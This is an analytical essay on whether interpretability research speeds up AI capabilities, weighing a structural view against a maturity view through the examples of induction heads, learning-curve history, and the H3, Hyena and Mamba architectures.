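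But this comparison favours the structural view, because identifying indirect objects is a narrow task. Some of the heads in the circuit have much wider uses. Induction heads, for example, can help whenever a text repeats itself, so improving on them would affect far more tokens than improving the choice between Mary and John. The example shows at most that a detailed and largely correct explanation of a circuit can leave a training team with nothing to change.

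### Why built-in structure tends to lose

A team that saw how to improve on a circuit would still have to build the improvement into the network, and such attempts have a poor record. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that rely on people's knowledge of a problem tend to lose eventually to general methods that use more computation. Built-in structure helps a small model because the model doesn't have to use data and parameters to learn it. A large model can learn the same structure or a better one, and the built-in version may then get in its way. If that applies to ideas from interpretability, even a correct and useful finding would bring only a temporary gain, and the gain would be smallest in the largest models. Scaling laws fit the approach Sutton favored, because they help developers use more computation well.

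Some important kinds of built-in structure have lasted, though. They include attention, residual connections (which add each layer's output to a running total), layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range) and better ways of representing a token's position. These make a network easier to train or let information move around in it more freely, without specifying how to do a particular task. Training by gradient descent still determines how the network uses them. The bitter lesson is therefore a good reason to expect little from hard-wiring a name mover into a transformer, but a much weaker reason to expect little from a new kind of layer that performs some general operation with less compute, even if the designer got the idea from a circuit.

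The history of deep learning gives the structural view some further support. Most advances have come from a mixture of high-level insight and trial and error, and very few from a detailed understanding of what goes on inside networks. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, found their ratio by experiment. This suggests that engineers can manage without explanations, and that any head start from an explanation would be short. But engineers had hardly any detailed explanations to draw on at the time, so their success is weak evidence about what they would do with them.

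### Whether interpretability costs performance

Another argument for low spillover is that making a model more interpretable often makes it less capable. Some techniques force a network to pass its information through a small set of concepts that people have named, or limit which of its parts can exchange information. These restrictions narrow the range of networks that training can produce, so the best restricted network may be worse than the best unrestricted one, although restrictions can also help when data is scarce. Hendrycks and his co-author quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". They point out that image classifiers have become more opaque with each generation, from decision trees to transformers.

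There is some evidence from inside networks too. Neurons that respond to only one kind of input are the easiest to interpret. According to *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models develop during training, Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that such neurons harm performance, and later work traced them to an early phase of training. But this finding is awkward evidence for the claim that interpretability has nothing to offer developers, because a team could use it to improve a model's design by discouraging such neurons during training.

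Nobody has established that the loss of performance is unavoidable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) proposes building sparsity or explicit concepts into models from the start, and treats it as an open question whether this can be done without much loss of capability. The argument also applies only to models designed to be interpretable, whereas most of the research in question explains ordinary models after training. A probe, for example, reads a model's activations without changing the model, so the performance loss from concept bottlenecks has no bearing on whether developers can learn something useful from a probe.

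### The record as evidence

Supporters of the structural view can also point to what has happened so far. In 2023 Nate Soares, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people understand it first, posted *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* on the forum LessWrong. He suggested that people could instead work out how modern AI systems function. One commenter objected that the two kinds of work are hard to separate, because good interpretability tools are debugging tools, and engineers in fields such as computer graphics progress much faster when they can see what their systems are computing. Someone replied by challenging the commenter to name a single state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and put that research's capabilities externalities at "pretty much zero". The best candidate anyone in the thread offered was Hyena, an architecture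 whose designers had cited work on induction heads.

Hendrycks, who comments on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dan H, makes the same claim and draws a stronger conclusion from it. He proposes that research counts as advancing safety in particular if it improves some safety goal without affecting general capabilities. He writes that transparency research has not affected general capabilities, so he thinks it qualifies. But his test also requires that the research has improved safety, and the 2022 post he co-wrote harshly criticizes transparency research for not helping to fix weaknesses in models and for missing its own goals. A field that has so far done little for either safety or capabilities has low absolute spillover, but nobody can calculate its relative spillover with any confidence.

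There are also now some examples of spillover. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports early successes in using models' internal workings to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Some researchers have used attention patterns to decide which parts of an answer to reward, and others to decide which attempts the model should learn from. The main challenge, according to the survey, is still to turn such insights into better algorithms systematically, which is roughly what we would expect if the structural view were right. But a young field would probably have few successes whichever view is right.

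### What the premises can and cannot establish

The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can see a design choice here" to "there is none", because the first claim only describes what people currently understand. Gradient descent finds good parameter values for a given network, but it doesn't test whether a different network would have done better. A circuit can hint at this by showing how much machinery the network needed for a simple job.

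Induction is a good example. An induction head uses information written by a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the operation takes two layers. A designer who knows this might give every attention head direct access to the preceding token, so that one layer would be enough. It would take experiments to find out whether this lowers a large model's loss, but it is a specific architectural change that follows fairly directly from the circuit.

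Finding a fault does not always lead to a repair. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences of the Mary-and-John type and required it to write the correct name, which is harder than preferring that name to the other one. It succeeded on 79.7% of them. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features to look for differences between the failures and the successes. The feature that best separated the two, which an automatic system had labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, was on average 56 times as strong in failures as in successes. It responded to sentences in which one person gave the other "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, but on only 19 of the other 255.

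This looked like a fault fixable by removing the feature. When the researchers removed it, the model got 2 of the 45 sentences right, down from 3. Sentences about keys remained difficult across five random versions of the test, but this feature was the best predictor of failure in only one. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failures just as well as the autoencoder's features did. The analysis had revealed a real problem, but sorting the results by object would have revealed it too, and the analysis gave the wrong explanation. This was a single feature in a small model, so it shows only that a plausible diagnosis can easily be wrong.

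The claim that circuits offer no guidance on design also depends partly on how researchers study circuits. A scaling law comes from comparing many training runs, so it contains information about the effect of changing a design choice. Most circuit research, as *Position* points out, examines a single model, often at a single moment in its training, so it cannot show what a different design would have done. Researchers could compare circuits across many runs, and a few have begun to intervene in training. One team changed when language models develop an internal representation of syntax, and confirmed that an improvement in grammar depended on that representation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science", without simple governing laws. If comparisons across runs produced such laws, they might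 resemble scaling laws much more closely than a circuit diagram does.

The argument also fits circuits better than it fits the field's other products. A probe turns activations into a number, and a developer can use that number to select training data or reward a model without knowing why the probe works. In that respect, a probe is as easy to adopt as a scaling law. But ease of adoption does not guarantee a benefit. Kaplan's rule was just as easy to adopt, and it led developers to build models that were too large.

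Even if gains are rare, the total spillover could still be large, because interpretability researchers publish a great many findings. The total depends on how many of those findings lead to gains and how large the gains are. Fourteen separate improvements of 10% would match the 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the Chinchilla rule, if the improvements multiplied together in full. They usually do not, so it would take more than fourteen. A single useless circuit or successful application is therefore only weak evidence for or against the structural view.

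Some of the premises are conceptual. By definition, a scaling law concerns loss and gives a value for a design choice, while a circuit consists of parameter values that training has already found. No experiment could overturn this, but it establishes only that a circuit needs an extra step before it can improve a model. The empirical questions are whether people can take that step, whether the gains survive in larger models, whether interpretability reduces performance, and whether engineers would soon have found the same improvements anyway. An architecture based on a circuit that kept a large compute-equivalent gain at scale would count against the structural view's answers, even though gradient descent would still have found the circuit on its own.

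## The case that interpretability is only less mature

The Mary-and-John circuit involves 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and explains how the model completes one kind of sentence. On the maturity view, nobody should have expected such a partial explanation to improve a model. People who hold this view expect capability gains, along with most of the safety benefits, once researchers can explain most of what a model does.

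### One body of knowledge with two uses

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who later helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stated the boldest version of this view in 2023. He thinks interpretability has done almost nothing for capabilities because it has revealed almost nothing about how networks work. He thinks it has done little for *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) for the same reason. In his view, people's ability to align a network and their ability to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it.

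Bushnaq expects real understanding of neural networks to bring large capability gains because engineers found current architectures mostly by guesswork, and he sees little sign that these architectures get the most out of the available hardware and data. He also doubts that knowledge about neural networks divides into one branch for making them powerful and another for directing them, any more than quantum mechanics divided into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. Some insights may help one purpose slightly more, but he doubts that anyone can tell in advance which ones will, and he expects that people will often find out only years after publication.

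If the proportion is strict, absolute spillover is tiny now only because understanding is still small, and relative spillover will stay the same as the field improves. But the argument doesn't determine the ratio of capability to safety. Two people could accept the argument and still disagree about whether a unit of safety brings a tenth of a unit of capability or ten units.

Bushnaq also thinks that directing a powerful system is probably harder than creating one, so anyone who solves alignment will have learned most of what it takes to build strong AI. This is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality, because if capability gains require less understanding than alignment does, they will come first, and relative spillover will be high until alignment catches up.

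He thinks alignment probably requires researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He sets a similar standard for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Researchers should be able to work out how it plays from its network and rewrite it as an ordinary program that no longer needs the network. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. To replace them, a programmer would have to work out everything they encode about grammar, facts and style, and the choice between Mary and John is a tiny part of that.

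A handwritten GPT-2 would be of little use in itself, since training a model of that quality is now cheap. But it would weaken the structural view's premise that gradient descent finds circuits without human help. People who could write circuits directly might be able to skip some of the training, or might notice that a different architecture could do the same job with much less computation. The bitter lesson suggests that handwritten parts would still perform worse than trained ones in large models, but nobody can test this until someone can write such parts.

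### What to do if the field succeeds

AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan came to a similar but more cautious conclusion in 2023. They knew of two architecture papers motivated by research on induction heads, but of no case where making a network more interpretable had made it more capable. They thought interpretability's potential to advance capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, there may be so few examples only because interpretability is too far behind the most advanced models to be useful for either purpose, and this could change once it catches up.

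Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that a few findings will probably account for most of the effect on capabilities. One candidate is an explanation of *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They imagine a breakthrough here that cuts the computation transformers need tenfold. That figure is hypothetical, but it is much larger than the 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the Chinchilla rule. When effects are this uneven, five harmless publications are poor evidence that the sixth will be harmless too. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore advise researchers to show insights that could greatly improve capabilities to a few trusted people first, and to publish the rest widely. They consider work on probes fairly safe, and the discovery of one more circuit safer still. They may underestimate the risk from probes,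 since a developer can use a probe's output as a reward without understanding it.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, shares the diagnosis but gives different advice. He thinks interpretability has done little for capabilities or alignment mostly because researchers are not very good at it yet, and that real success would help both. If the field remains this weak, he says, researchers should do something else. But he expects interpretability to do much more good on balance than most capabilities research. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post about an architecture inspired by work on induction heads, he argues that barriers to publishing would damage a young academic field, and that building the field matters more than some spillover. He would even welcome capabilities researchers, because they would otherwise work on capabilities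 directly.

Nanda cares more about which projects researchers choose than about whether they publish. He suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. If it would, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. This test is easier to apply than a general rule against causing harm, but it identifies only direct spillover. Nanda accepts that limit because he thinks worrying about indirect spillover would paralyse the field.

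In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares argues that some of the research should eventually be kept private. He supports interpretability, guesses that the field is not close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and accepts that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expects that if the field succeeded enough to meaningfully reduce the danger from AI, it would find serious capability improvements before it removed the danger. Researchers would have to stop publishing before then. He proposes a network of people at different organisations who share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He considers it much more important to keep ordinary capabilities research private than interpretability research.

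One commenter replied that Soares underestimates the harm secrecy would do because he treats interpretability as a search for great insights. Much of it consists of tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Soares's plan also requires researchers to recognise a dangerous insight before they publish it, and Bushnaq doubts that they can. The promise not to use findings may matter more than the secrecy, since the team that fitted the 2020 scaling laws also trained GPT-3.

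### Whether capabilities would gain more than safety

Garrett Baker, who comments on LessWrong as D0TheMath, believes that interpretability will help capabilities more than alignment. He argues that people can use almost any advance in interpretability for either purpose, but that alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. An advance may therefore do more harm than good, even if it would do more good were the two problems equally hard and equally popular.

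In the discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Baker adds that far more papers had used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, and that steering was the only new alignment method he knew of that had come from it. Other commenters suggested two more, a related steering method and a technique for editing what a model has learned. Baker blames the imbalance on open-ended exploration, arguing that researchers who study whatever looks interesting in a transformer will mostly find things that are easy to use, and that most of those will be useful for capabilities. He recommends studying how models represent values instead, and expects a general solution to superposition to do more harm than good. Nanda disagrees. He considers superposition one of the field's biggest open problems and thinks solving it is well worth the spillover.

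Another commenter questioned the step from "easier" to "will benefit more". A problem may be easy because there are many ways to solve it, so one more may not help at all. If a problem is so hard that nobody has a workable approach, a single new one could help enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that capabilities researchers have 20 independent ways past an obstacle, each with a 20% chance of working, while alignment researchers have three ways past theirs, each with a 5% chance. One more method as good as those they already have would raise the capabilities researchers' chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, from about 99%, and the alignment researchers' chance by about 4 points, from 14%.

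This reply is convincing when a new method would only replace others that work just as well, but less so when improvements accumulate. A developer who has already made training cheaper in ten ways still wants an eleventh, even if the gains don't fully multiply. Having many capabilities researchers also has two opposing effects. It makes it more likely that somebody will exploit a published finding, but also that somebody would soon have found the same improvement without it. Baker considers only the first effect. His conclusion could still be right, but he would need evidence about how much sooner published findings lead to these improvements.

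### Learning curves before 2020

The history of scaling laws is the best support for the maturity view, because researchers were fitting similar curves long before anyone used them to plan large language models. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) wanted to choose between classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Training every candidate on a large database was impractical for their laboratory, AT&T Bell Laboratories. Training them all on a small sample and keeping the best is risky, because learning curves can cross. The classifier that does best with 10,000 examples may not do best with 60,000.

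They assumed that, with enough data, error on new examples falls towards a limit while error on the training examples rises towards the same limit:

test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

Here l is the number of training examples, a is the limit, and b and α describe how far away the errors start and how fast they approach it. The sum of the two errors is always 2a. The difference is 2b/l^α, which forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Two or three cheap training runs are therefore enough to estimate all three constants. With invented numbers:

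- With 1,000 examples, the test error is 12% and the training error is 4%. They add up to 16%, so a is 8%.
- With 4,000 examples, the errors are 10% and 6%. The difference has fallen from 8 points to 4 while the data has quadrupled, so α is 0.5.
- With 64,000 examples, the difference should be 1 point, which gives a predicted test error of 8.5%.

The formula for test error has the same form as the Chinchilla formula with model size held fixed, and it came 29 years earlier.

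Cortes and colleagues used their method to decide whether to spend three weeks training a modified version of LeNet, a network for reading handwritten digits, on all 60,000 examples. After 12,000 examples, it was clear that the new network would be better than the old one, but not by how much. From three data points, they predicted that its error on the full database would be less than half that of the old network. They went ahead with the training, and the result agreed well with the prediction. Two of the researchers, Cortes and Jackel, also patented a way to estimate how far poor data limits accuracy (*Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*).

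Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran a much larger study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which measured how error falls with more data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each dataset into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best model for each subset. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time across many graphics processors. Error followed a power law in all four fields, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was 0.066, so doubling the data reduced the loss by only about 4%. The best model size grew roughly as the amount of data to the power of 0.7.

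Hestness and colleagues proposed that developers use the curves to compare architectures on small datasets, decide whether to collect more data or buy more computing power, and estimate how much computation a given accuracy would take. Developers could also use them to find faults. When their own language models did worse than predicted on larger datasets, the researchers took this as a sign of badly chosen settings, and raising the batch sizes and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. In *Focus on the Future, Learn from the Past*, Andrew Ng, who led the Baidu team, calls its result a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws. Dario Amodei, who later guided the OpenAI work, had been the first author of a 2016 Baidu paper in which a speech recogniser improved as a power law in the amount of training data.

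### What was missing until 2020

Part of what researchers lacked was knowledge. According to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), earlier studies had found power laws in the amount of data but gave no way to predict a particular model's performance, and no computationally efficient way to choose a model that would follow the curve. Hestness and colleagues recommended a model size for a given dataset but did not say how to split a fixed amount of compute between model size and data, a question Kaplan and colleagues addressed in 2020.

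Computing power was another limit. The Baidu researchers often ran out of memory when they trained their largest models on their largest datasets, and their longest runs took six weeks. Their language models were also recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. The architecture changes they tried moved the whole error curve up or down but did not make error fall faster as data grew. Transformers, which appeared the same year, were later found to improve faster than LSTMs as computation increased.

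In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen thinks the architecture mattered less than the willingness to spend. He argues that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that the main advantage of transformers is efficiency. But efficiency determines what people can afford. A 29-fold penalty, the larger of the two that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs, would have raised the cost of a training run from a few million dollars to something like a hundred million.

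Branwen is more persuasive about funding. He writes that language models at this scale needed more data and computation than anyone would risk until a few believers obtained a few million dollars' worth of computing. Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and staff, but he thinks they did not believe that simple networks would keep improving as they grew. He quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that the ideas already existed and the last missing piece was conviction. Even GPT-3 did not convince everyone at once. By Branwen's count, five months after its release no other developer had announced a model of the same type with more than 17 billion parameters, about a tenth of GPT-3's size.

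Twenty-seven years passed between the Bell Laboratories paper and GPT-3. Someone who looked in 2010 for spillover from learning curves would have found very little, but would have been wrong to conclude that learning curves had nothing to offer developers of large models. Interpretability could likewise prove useful to those developers later, even if it has produced little spillover so far.

### How much the argument can bear

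The comparison is weaker than it looks, because even the early learning-curve papers helped people make decisions. In 1993 the decision was whether to spend three weeks training one network, and by 2022 it was how to divide the budget for a model with tens of billions of parameters. This is what the structural view predicts for research that relates error to things a developer can choose. If interpretability were following the same path, it should already be producing small decision rules.

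The curves also faced different obstacles from the one that the maturity view attributes to interpretability. Cortes and colleagues understood their classifiers' errors well enough to predict them accurately, and large-scale use then had to wait mainly for computers, transformers and money. On the maturity view, interpretability does not yet explain enough. A field can have either problem without the other. For example, cheaper computing would make a large model easier to analyse, but that alone would not reveal how to improve it.

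A comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* gives another reason circumstances might change. As models become more expensive, so does tinkering with architectures, and developers may then turn to interpretability for ideas. But scaling laws give them less reason to do so, because they can test an idea on small models and estimate how it will do in large ones. Hestness and colleagues recommended this in 2017. Developers would have the most reason to turn to interpretability where small experiments mislead, as they did when Kaplan and colleagues overestimated the best model size.

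Nobody has measured how safety benefits and capability gains rise together as understanding improves, so proportionality is more an assertion than a finding. The field has also produced too little of either to suggest a ratio. Some people who worry about spillover also reject strict proportionality, at least implicitly. Baker thinks that research on values would help alignment much more than capabilities, and Hobbhahn and Chan rate some kinds of research as far riskier than others. If they are right, the ratio depends on what researchers study, and the field may not have a single ratio. The argument for some link is much stronger, because it would be odd if a detailed understanding of a machine never helped anyone improve it.

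Supporters can also too easily blame any lack of spillover on the field's youth. Unless someone specifies in advance what maturity would look like, they can give the same answer every year. Bushnaq's test is valuable because it specifies this, but it is so demanding that the field could make great progress for a decade and still fail it. The view needs tests that researchers could pass sooner, especially as the record so far fits both views.

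There may also be little spillover because few interpretability researchers have tried to produce any. Nanda says he would be sad if making models better became the way to gain status in the field. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points to the study of outlier values and *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a lot of attention for no obvious reason. He says this work has led to numerous fundamental improvements, although much of it may have been informal and relied on intuition and trial and error. He wants researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. If he is right, developers can benefit from looking inside models long before anyone can write GPT-2 by hand, and spillover could grow quickly if more researchers aimed for it.

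### Where the two views would disagree about the future

If the maturity view is right, capability gains should grow as researchers explain more of what models do, and safety benefits should grow at about the same time. On the structural view, better explanations could make interpretability much more useful for safety while developers still got nearly all their capability gains from other sources. If researchers could reliably find hidden goals in large models, and this had no effect on how anyone designed or trained the next model, supporters of the maturity view could no longer blame the lack of spillover on a lack of understanding.

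The views also differ about which findings should help most. On the maturity view, this should depend mainly on how much of a model's computation a finding explains, so a general mechanism should help more than a narrow circuit, and a deep explanation more than a shallow one. On the structural view, it should depend mainly on whether developers can use the finding directly, so a probe that nobody fully understands could help them more than a complete account of a circuit. Induction heads are both general and unusually well explained, so on the maturity view they should be among the first findings to lead to a better architecture.

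## Whether findings about circuits have changed model architectures

Within a year of the main paper on induction heads, engineers used its findings to design a new kind of layer. Later layers that do a similar job now make up most of Kimi K3, an open-weight language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. This is the hardest case for the structural view, which holds that engineers cannot learn what to build from a circuit. But many of the ideas behind these layers are older than the discovery of induction heads, so the discovery may have sped up their development only a little.

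### What an induction head does

Suppose a text contains the tokens "Ada Quill wrote to Ada". A model that has never seen this name can still guess that "Quill" comes next, because it did last time. Two attention heads in different layers produce the guess:

1. A previous-token head copies a record of each token to the position after it. The activations at "Quill" now include the information that "Ada" came just before.
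2. At the second "Ada", the induction head searches for a position whose record matches the current token, and finds "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" to the output, which raises its probability.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies these heads by showing a model a random sequence twice and checking which heads help it continue the repetition.

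Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when most of the in-context learning also appeared. When they changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, the timing of in-context learning shifted too. Disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and they rated its strength as only medium.

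Later experiments extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, with every induction head disabled, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. This evidence is strong, but it covers only one artificial task and models far smaller than today's best.

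Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that training in a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and found that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time this takes grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple it. This is a kind of scaling law that relates a circuit's emergence to text length, which a training team chooses. Circuit research seldom provides such a link, and this one has so far been shown only for a minimal task.

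The 2022 research came from Anthropic, and its authors included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who had worked on the first scaling laws for language models. They presented it as a possible way to make models safer. If this safety research led to better architectures, it is an example of capability spillover in the full sense.

### How H3 turned the circuit into a design problem

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. A *state-space model* avoids this by carrying forward a memory of fixed size:

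x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i

y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

Here u_i is the input at position i, x_i is the memory and y_i is the output. In the state-space models of 2022, the matrices A, B, C and D were the same at every position. These models could generate each new token without rereading the text, but they predicted language much worse than transformers did.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two artificial tasks, citing the argument of Olsson and colleagues that the ability to solve such tasks explains most in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears twice and the model has to recall which token followed it the first time. In *associative recall*, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Two-layer models achieved these accuracies:

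| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state-space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (GSS), another | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new layer | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The researchers concluded that existing state-space models lacked two abilities. They could not reliably remember the token that came after a particular event, or compare tokens from different parts of a sequence. H3 supplies both:

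output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three projections of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. SSM_shift is a state-space model that stores the last few tokens, and SSM_diag is one that can store information for the whole sequence. In the example, when the layer reaches "2", the shift part supplies the preceding "a", and multiplying by V combines the two. The diagonal part stores the result. At the final "a", multiplying by Q retrieves the stored "2" because the tokens match.

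The shift part plays the same role as the previous-token head, so a single H3 layer can do what a transformer needs two layers to do. In this case, at least, an account of a circuit led to a specific choice of layer.

### What H3 gained

Researchers usually report language-modelling results as *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text:

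| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between state-space models and transformers, and the hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer by one point of perplexity, which is a reduction in loss of about 0.05. The Chinchilla formula implies that a transformer of this size would need roughly 24% more parameters to achieve the same reduction. If a training step takes about the same compute in both models, this is a compute-equivalent gain of a little over 1.2. The estimate is rough because the formula was fitted to different text and larger models.

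The GSS hybrid weakens the case that the circuit explains this gain. GSS alone had failed the induction-head task almost completely, yet with two attention layers it achieved about four-fifths of the H3 hybrid's reduction in loss. Attention can evidently supply the recall that the other layers lack. By the same rough calculation, using H3 instead of GSS for those layers was equivalent to only about 5% more computation.

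The hybrid also generated text faster than a transformer. With 1.3 billion parameters and a prompt of 512 tokens, it generated 1,980 tokens a second, compared with 1,340 for the transformer. With 1,536 tokens, the figures were 1,240 and 520, a ratio of 2.4. This advantage comes from the fixed-size memory that state-space models already had, but H3 made them good enough at language for the speed to be useful. The researchers also wrote a faster algorithm for training on graphics processors, without drawing on interpretability. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes the algorithm as a direct ancestor of later hardware-aware methods.

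### Hyena, and a test that was too easy

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 and removed attention altogether. Hyena alternates between long convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on distance, and multiplication by numbers computed from the input. The designers chose which properties of attention to imitate using recall and induction tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They report that at 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. The Hyena operation was also twice as fast as well-optimised attention on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000.

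The gain disappeared in a comparison with a stronger transformer. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models of five architectures and then asked which tokens the attention-free ones got wrong. They separated out tokens that complete a pair already seen in the text, leaving out pairs common enough for a model to have memorised in training. The losses for two of their smaller models were:

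| Tokens | Transformer, 125 million parameters | Hyena, 158 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated pair (6.4% of tokens) | 0.77 | 1.61 |
| All others | 2.52 | 2.51 |
| Overall | 2.40 | 2.45 |

Hyena was as good as the transformer at everything except recall. Its loss was 0.84 higher on the 6.4% of tokens that required recall, which adds about 0.054 to its average loss and accounts for the whole gap between the two models. Across the architectures Arora and colleagues compared, recall explained 82% of the gap on average. A transformer with 70 million parameters was better at recall than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

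As the structural view's first premise states, a circuit describes only a means by which a model reaches its loss, but a general enough mechanism can still account for a measurable part of that loss. The 0.054 is almost as large as the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, and nearly 800 times the upper limit calculated earlier for the Mary-and-John circuit.

Hyena had nevertheless solved the artificial recall tasks. Arora and colleagues explain that each sequence in those tasks contained one question, always in the same place, and drew on fewer than 50 possible tokens. Ordinary text requires many recalls at unpredictable distances, from a vocabulary of thousands. A convolution with fixed weights looks back by preset distances, so it needs a wider network to cover longer texts. Attention does not need the extra width, because it can find a match at any position. The researchers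 proposed a harder test, *multi-query associative recall*, in which a model has to answer several questions at varying positions.

Arora and colleagues also tried the obvious repair, adding attention only at positions where a pair of tokens repeats. Hybrids of this type closed up to 97.4% of the gap to transformers. A simple convolutional model outperformed the transformer baseline after fewer than 10% of its layers were changed. The repair adds computation exactly where an induction head would be useful, but they located the weakness by sorting errors on ordinary text, which doesn't require looking inside a model.

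### Mamba and selective memory

The next step was to vary the memory update by token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, say they designed their layer with intuition from two artificial tasks, induction heads and *selective copying*. In selective copying, a model has to remember some tokens and ignore others that appear between them. Earlier state-space models could not do this well because they updated their memory the same way at every position. Mamba computes parts of the update from the current token, including a quantity that controls how strongly the token changes the memory. When this quantity is large, the layer mostly replaces what it has stored, and when it is near zero, the layer skips the token.

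Replacing the fixed memory in an H3 network with a selective one lowered perplexity from 10.30 to 8.95 in models of about 350 million parameters. This was a much larger improvement than the H3 hybrid made over a transformer, though from a weaker starting point. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size. Gu and Dao report that Mamba matched transformers twice its size, but those were older public models. With the same training computation, Mamba models of up to 1.3 billion parameters did about as well as transformers trained with the best recipe they knew, so the main benefit at that scale was more efficient inference.

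The induction-head task was a test as well as an inspiration. Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and still solved the task perfectly on sequences of a million tokens, while no other method worked beyond twice its training length. The task is easier than its length suggests, because the model only has to keep one association in memory and ignore everything else. Mamba's memory has a fixed size, so it would fail to repeat a long enough passage word for word. A transformer doesn't have this limit because it keeps a record of every token.

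### The hybrid models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the layers in Kimi K3 use a different memory rule. In basic *linear attention*, the memory is a matrix that stores associations between keys and values, and each new association is simply added to it. If the same key first has the value 1 and later the value 4, the memory returns 5. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh combined two corrections in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024):

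S_t = S_(t−1)·α_t(I − β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ) + β_t·v_t·k_tᵀ

S is the memory, k_t is the current key, which has length 1, and v_t is the current value. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. β_t sets how far the new value replaces the old one stored under the same key, and this replacement step is the *delta rule*. With β_t = 1, the memory in the example returns 4, and with β_t = 0.5 it returns 2.5. α_t lets the model fade the whole memory when the subject changes.

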